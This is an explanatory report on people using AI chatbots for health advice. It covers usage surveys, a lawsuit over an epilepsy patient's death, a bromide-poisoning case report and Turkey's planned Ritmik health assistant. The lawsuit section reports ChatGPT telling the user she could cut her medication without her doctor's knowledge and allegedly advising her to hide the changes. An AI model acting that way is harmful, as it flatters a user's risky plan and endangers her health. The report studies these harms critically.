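When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it announced that over 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. That was more than a quarter of its weekly users. The figure came from OpenAI's own analysis of anonymised conversations, and the company had a health product to promote. "Health and wellness" is also a broad category, which may include both people planning high-protein dinners and people with chest pain.

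Independent polls suggest that the usage figure is plausible. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found in 2024 that about one adult in six used AI chatbots for health information at least once a month. In its poll of early 2026, about a third of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. The two questions are too different to show how fast use grew.

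Less data is available for Turkey. In the national statistics office's 2025 household survey, about one in five people aged 16 to 74, or roughly 12 million, had used generative AI. The share was about twice as high among those under 25. These figures cover use for any purpose, not just health questions, and the number of users was probably higher by late 2026.

### Asking a chatbot and going without a doctor

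In KFF's 2026 poll, about four in ten of those who had asked a chatbot about their physical health had not followed up with a doctor or other professional. For mental health, it was nearly six in ten. About three in ten adults had asked about physical health, so roughly one American adult in eight had asked a chatbot about a physical problem without following up with a professional.

Many health questions need no doctor, such as how long a cold lasts or what a word in a test report means, so this figure doesn't mean that one adult in eight is taking a risk. A chatbot that settles such a question saves an appointment. The worry is about a much smaller group, people who needed care and stayed away because of the answer, or who changed a treatment because of it. A survey question about follow-up can't separate them from the rest.

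It can also miss people who do see a doctor. A patient may attend every appointment and still change their medication between visits without telling the doctor. A pollster would record that patient as having followed up.

American habits may not carry over to Turkey either. Some of KFF's respondents used a chatbot because they couldn't afford care or get an appointment. Turkey has one of the highest rates of doctor visits in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, so fewer people there may rely on a chatbot alone. But a long wait for a particular specialist could lead people to use a chatbot.

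### The death of Bowen Wan

DHA opened its story on Kılınç with the death of a woman with epilepsy in the United States. She was almost certainly Bowen Wan, a Chinese national and 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who died in February 2026. Wan's parents sued OpenAI on 27 October, 17 days before DHA published its interview.

*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) draws on the complaint and an investigation by The New York Times. Wan had epilepsy from youth and controlled it with medication until about 2021, when the drugs began to work less well. She then had seizures almost every day, went on disability leave from Amazon and mostly stayed at home for fear of having one in public. She began using ChatGPT in 2023. By 2025 she was averaging more than 1,500 messages a week, written in Chinese, and told the chatbot she saw it as a friend.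 Amazon laid her off late that year.

The messages themselves are the most solid evidence. Wan had ChatGPT draft requests to her doctor for a lower dose of an antidepressant. She also asked whether they could cut the pills themselves without telling the doctor, and ChatGPT replied, "yes, you can absolutely do that." It called this a common form of "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tacitly permit. Several medical professionals told The New York Times that they had never heard the term. In Harrison Dupré's account, this exchange seems to concern the antidepressant, not the epilepsy drug, but it shows how the chatbot responded to a plan to change a dose without telling a doctor.

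According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents filed in a California state court and allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed a plan for coming off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping their daughter alive. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* reports that they also allege the chatbot advised her to hide the changes from her doctors. The suit also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and includes product-liability claims, which treat ChatGPT as a defective product. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegation that reducing the drug contributed to her death.

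OpenAI could argue in its defence that Wan used ChatGPT in a way it had warned against. In its terms of use, the company tells people not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice, and since October 2025 it has prohibited tailored medical advice without the involvement of a licensed professional under its usage policies. The obvious reply is that a warning in the terms is a weak defence if the chatbot keeps offering the advice.

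Wan used ChatGPT for more than two years, during which OpenAI changed the default model several times. GPT-4o was the default from May 2024 to August 2025, and versions of GPT-5 followed, although paying users could still choose GPT-4o for a time. Only the date and settings of each message could show which model wrote it.

Harrison Dupré reports that Wan died of a seizure. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, opens with a summary that gives the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. This term covers deaths of people with epilepsy for which doctors find no other cause, and these often follow a seizure. The Straits Times labels the summary as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for the cause of death.

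None of the tests in the earlier sections would have caught this kind of failure. Most scored a single reply to a single message. Wan talked for months with a chatbot that she treated as a companion. A model that gives a sensible first answer about stopping a drug may still give in by the hundredth message. The closest parallel is the study of children's symptoms, in which a chatbot went along with a parent's plan to change the dose of an ADHD medicine.

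Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports a similar claim by another family. The parents of Samuel Nelson, a college student, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in May, alleging that their son died of an overdose after following ChatGPT's advice on combining substances.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

The best-known medical case comes from *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, three doctors in Seattle, published in 2025 in a journal of clinical cases. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to leave, and the hospital detained him for psychiatric care.

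When he improved, he said he had read that table salt was bad for him and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Bromide was a common sedative a century ago, and doctors then knew its effects well, but poisoning is now so rare that few would think of it. The laboratory's equipment also measured bromide as chloride, so his chloride level appeared too high. A specific test found a bromide level more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

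The doctors never saw the man's conversation, but from the timing they thought he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It came with a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the answer may have been reasonable for a purpose other than the man's. Draelos and colleagues found that this failure to ask a necessary question before answering was the most common fault in their test.

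### What a single case can and cannot show

A good case report establishes that a kind of harm can happen, and its greatest value is often in tracing the steps that led to it. The bromide report identifies several points at which someone could have prevented the harm. The chatbot could have asked what the substitute was for, the seller could have printed a clearer warning, and the man could have checked with a pharmacist.

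The two Seattle cases have strong evidence for opposite ends of that chain. In the bromide case, the poison almost certainly caused the illness, because the doctors measured it and the patient got better once he stopped taking it. The evidence for the chatbot's role is his memory and the doctors' later experiment. In Wan's case, the messages survive, so there is much less doubt about what the chatbot wrote, but it is uncertain whether the drug reduction led to her death.

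Settling that link requires knowing what would have happened if Wan had not used ChatGPT. She was already having seizures almost daily while taking her medication. Sudden unexpected death affects about one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year, and the risk is much higher for people with frequent convulsive seizures. She might therefore have died even if she had never used a chatbot. But stopping an anti-seizure drug can cause more frequent and more severe seizures, which is why doctors supervise it closely, and mistakes are more dangerous for a patient whose epilepsy is poorly controlled. She might also have reduced the drug without ChatGPT's help, since she was unhappy with the drug's effects. A civil court in California would require only proof that the product was, more probably than not, a substantial factor in the harm.

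Case reports are even weaker evidence of how often such harm happens, because they include only the cases that someone noticed. If one in 100 million of ChatGPT's weekly health users came to serious harm each week, there would be about 120 cases a year worldwide. At one in a million, there would be about 12,000. A handful of published cases is compatible with both rates, because nobody knows what share of cases gets reported.

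Reports of harm also leave out the people a chatbot helped. In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o told one participant who described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to go to hospital at once. A real patient who followed that advice and survived would have no reason to sue, and few journals would publish the case. So even a long list of harms can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good overall.

### The statement that Turkey has had no such case

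Kılınç told DHA that no life-threatening case of this kind had occurred in Turkey so far. This is believable as a report of what a well-connected physician has heard, but it is poor evidence that Turkish users are safer than American ones.

One reason is that far fewer people in Turkey probably ask chatbots about their health. The three cases above all come from the United States, where about 90 million adults do so if KFF's figure of one in three is right. If a third of Turkey's 12 million users of generative AI do the same, that is four million people. At the American rate of three known cases per 90 million, we would expect about 0.13 known cases in Turkey, with about an 88% chance of none. Three is certainly an undercount, but even with ten known American cases, we would expect fewer than one in Turkey. Kılınç's observation is therefore what we would expect if the risk were the same in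 both countries.

That calculation assumes that cases come to light equally often in both countries, which is doubtful. For a harmful answer to become a known case, the patient or a relative has to mention the chatbot, or a doctor has to ask about it. Somebody has to connect the answer with the illness. Then a doctor has to write up the case, or a lawyer or journalist has to take an interest. If doctors learned of the chatbot in one case out of five and published one in 20 of those, only one case in 100 would become public.

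The patient in the bromide case mentioned ChatGPT only after he had recovered enough to explain what he had done. Wan could not give an account, and the public knows about her because her messages survived and her parents went to a lawyer. A patient who dies at home with a locked phone may leave no sign that a chatbot was involved.

Turkey has a national centre that collects reports of suspected side effects from medicines. But a seizure after somebody stops a drug is not a side effect in the usual sense. The report would probably describe a patient who did not take their medication, and could easily omit the advice that led them to stop.

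Emergency departments could learn more at little expense by asking patients whether they had consulted a chatbot before coming and what it had told them. A few months of answers from several hospitals would reveal delays in seeking care that no individual doctor would think worth publishing, though the survey would still miss people who never reached hospital. Kılınç, as president-elect of the Turkish Thoracic Society, is well placed to ask lung specialists whether they have seen patients who stopped using an inhaler or put off a visit after asking an AI.

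### Ritmik, the state's own assistant

Two weeks after Kılınç complained that people use AI without any control, the Turkish government announced its own health assistant, Ritmik. It will be part of e-Nabız ("e-Pulse"), the Health Ministry's personal health record system. The system won third prize for digital transformation in a European public-sector award for 2023–24, according to the European Institute of Public Administration's entry *e-Nabız*.

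Şuayıp Birinci, the deputy health minister, described Ritmik in Anadolu Ajansı's *"Ritmik" 86 milyon vatandaşın kişisel sağlık asistanı olacak*, published on 27 November. Ritmik will review all of a user's test results in e-Nabız, point out changes and give advice based on them. It may tell the user to have a particular test, or warn that a medicine they take makes the skin sensitive to sunlight. It will also cover disease risks, drug interactions and diet, and should soon be able to estimate the calories in a meal from a photo. Birinci said the ministry would release it by the end of the year and have a fuller version ready by the end of February.

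Ritmik's symptom function is the closest to Kılınç's concern. Haberler's *HIMSS Avrasya konferansı Antalya'da başladı, e-Nabız'ı Ritmik güçlendirecek* (2026) reports that people will be able to describe their complaints to Ritmik, learn which speciality to consult and receive a message when an appointment opens. The idea isn't entirely new, since the official guide to e-Nabız already lists functions called "Neyim Var?" ("What's wrong with me?") and "Smart Assistant". Kocabıyık's *E-Nabız kilo verdirecek! Obezitede ‘akıllı’ takip* (2026) also mentions plans to transfer data from smartwatches as part of a campaign against obesity.

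Access to records could make Ritmik more useful than an ordinary chatbot. A user who asks about a cough may not think to mention a blood pressure drug that commonly causes one, but the prescription will be on file. If a patient asks about stopping an epilepsy drug, Ritmik could use the records to find why it was prescribed.

More data does not always lead to safer advice, though. ChatGPT Health missed ketoacidosis only when it had the laboratory results. Records can also be out of date, and a normal blood test from March is of little use in assessing chest pain in December.

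Sending people to the right speciality is also a different task from judging urgency. If a person with a blood clot in the lung described breathlessness, Ritmik could correctly name chest medicine and offer to report when an appointment becomes free, but waiting for that appointment could be dangerous. Suppose a million people a month described symptoms to Ritmik, 1% of them had an emergency and it missed one emergency in 20. It would give 500 people a month advice that was not urgent enough. These numbers are invented, but with a target population of 86 million, the ministry needs to know the real ones before it relies on the symptom function.

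Anadolu's report of the interview gives no accuracy figures and does not name the underlying model or mention a trial. Such omissions are normal for a launch announcement, and the ministry may have tested the system thoroughly. If so, it should publish the results, ideally with the share of emergencies the system missed and the wording of the test cases. Otherwise doctors will know as little about Ritmik's reliability as they do about that of the five models in Kılınç's study.

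### Which rules apply

Several general laws in Turkey already bear on health chatbots, so "without any control" is an overstatement. The data protection law treats health information as a special category with stricter conditions. A 1928 law allows only qualified doctors to practise medicine. The 2021 medical device regulation, which follows the European Union's, covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment.

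The last of these depends heavily on the maker's stated purpose. A company that presents its chatbot as a general assistant can usually stay outside the device rules, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. This gap strengthens Kılınç's complaint. Ritmik comes closer to falling under the rules, because the ministry presents it as a health assistant that reads test results and recommends further tests. Birinci did not tell Anadolu whether the ministry regards it as a medical device.

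Privacy is a separate concern that predates Ritmik. Pala (2024), an opposition member of parliament and a professor, submitted a written question to the health minister about the security and confidentiality of the data in e-Nabız. The risk has grown with the archive, which the health minister, Kemal Memişoğlu, said held 13 billion digital examination records (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bakan Memişoğlu*). An assistant that also stores what people type about their fears and habits would add information that many patients never tell a doctor.

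Minutes of the Turkish parliament (TBMM) list a presentation to its AI commission by Özgür Sezer, the head of the ministry's health information systems, on a department for AI and new technologies and its projects. Such a briefing can inform legislators, but it does not replace independent testing of a particular product.

The ministry has a stricter arrangement for its breast-screening AI, which had analysed more than 330,000 mammograms by July 2026. Memişoğlu said it marks suspicious areas and leaves the final assessment to a doctor. Ritmik will address patients directly, so nobody will check its answers before patients read them. A partial remedy would be to pass certain conversations to a nurse or doctor, such as those that mention chest pain, breathing trouble or stopping a prescribed drug.

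Ritmik has one advantage over ChatGPT as a source of evidence. If the ministry keeps the conversations and the law allows it to link them to hospital records, it could count how many people Ritmik advised to wait and how many of them needed emergency care within days. Case reports lack the first number, which is needed to calculate how often harm occurs. The linked records could also reveal harm that no patient or doctor had thought to report.
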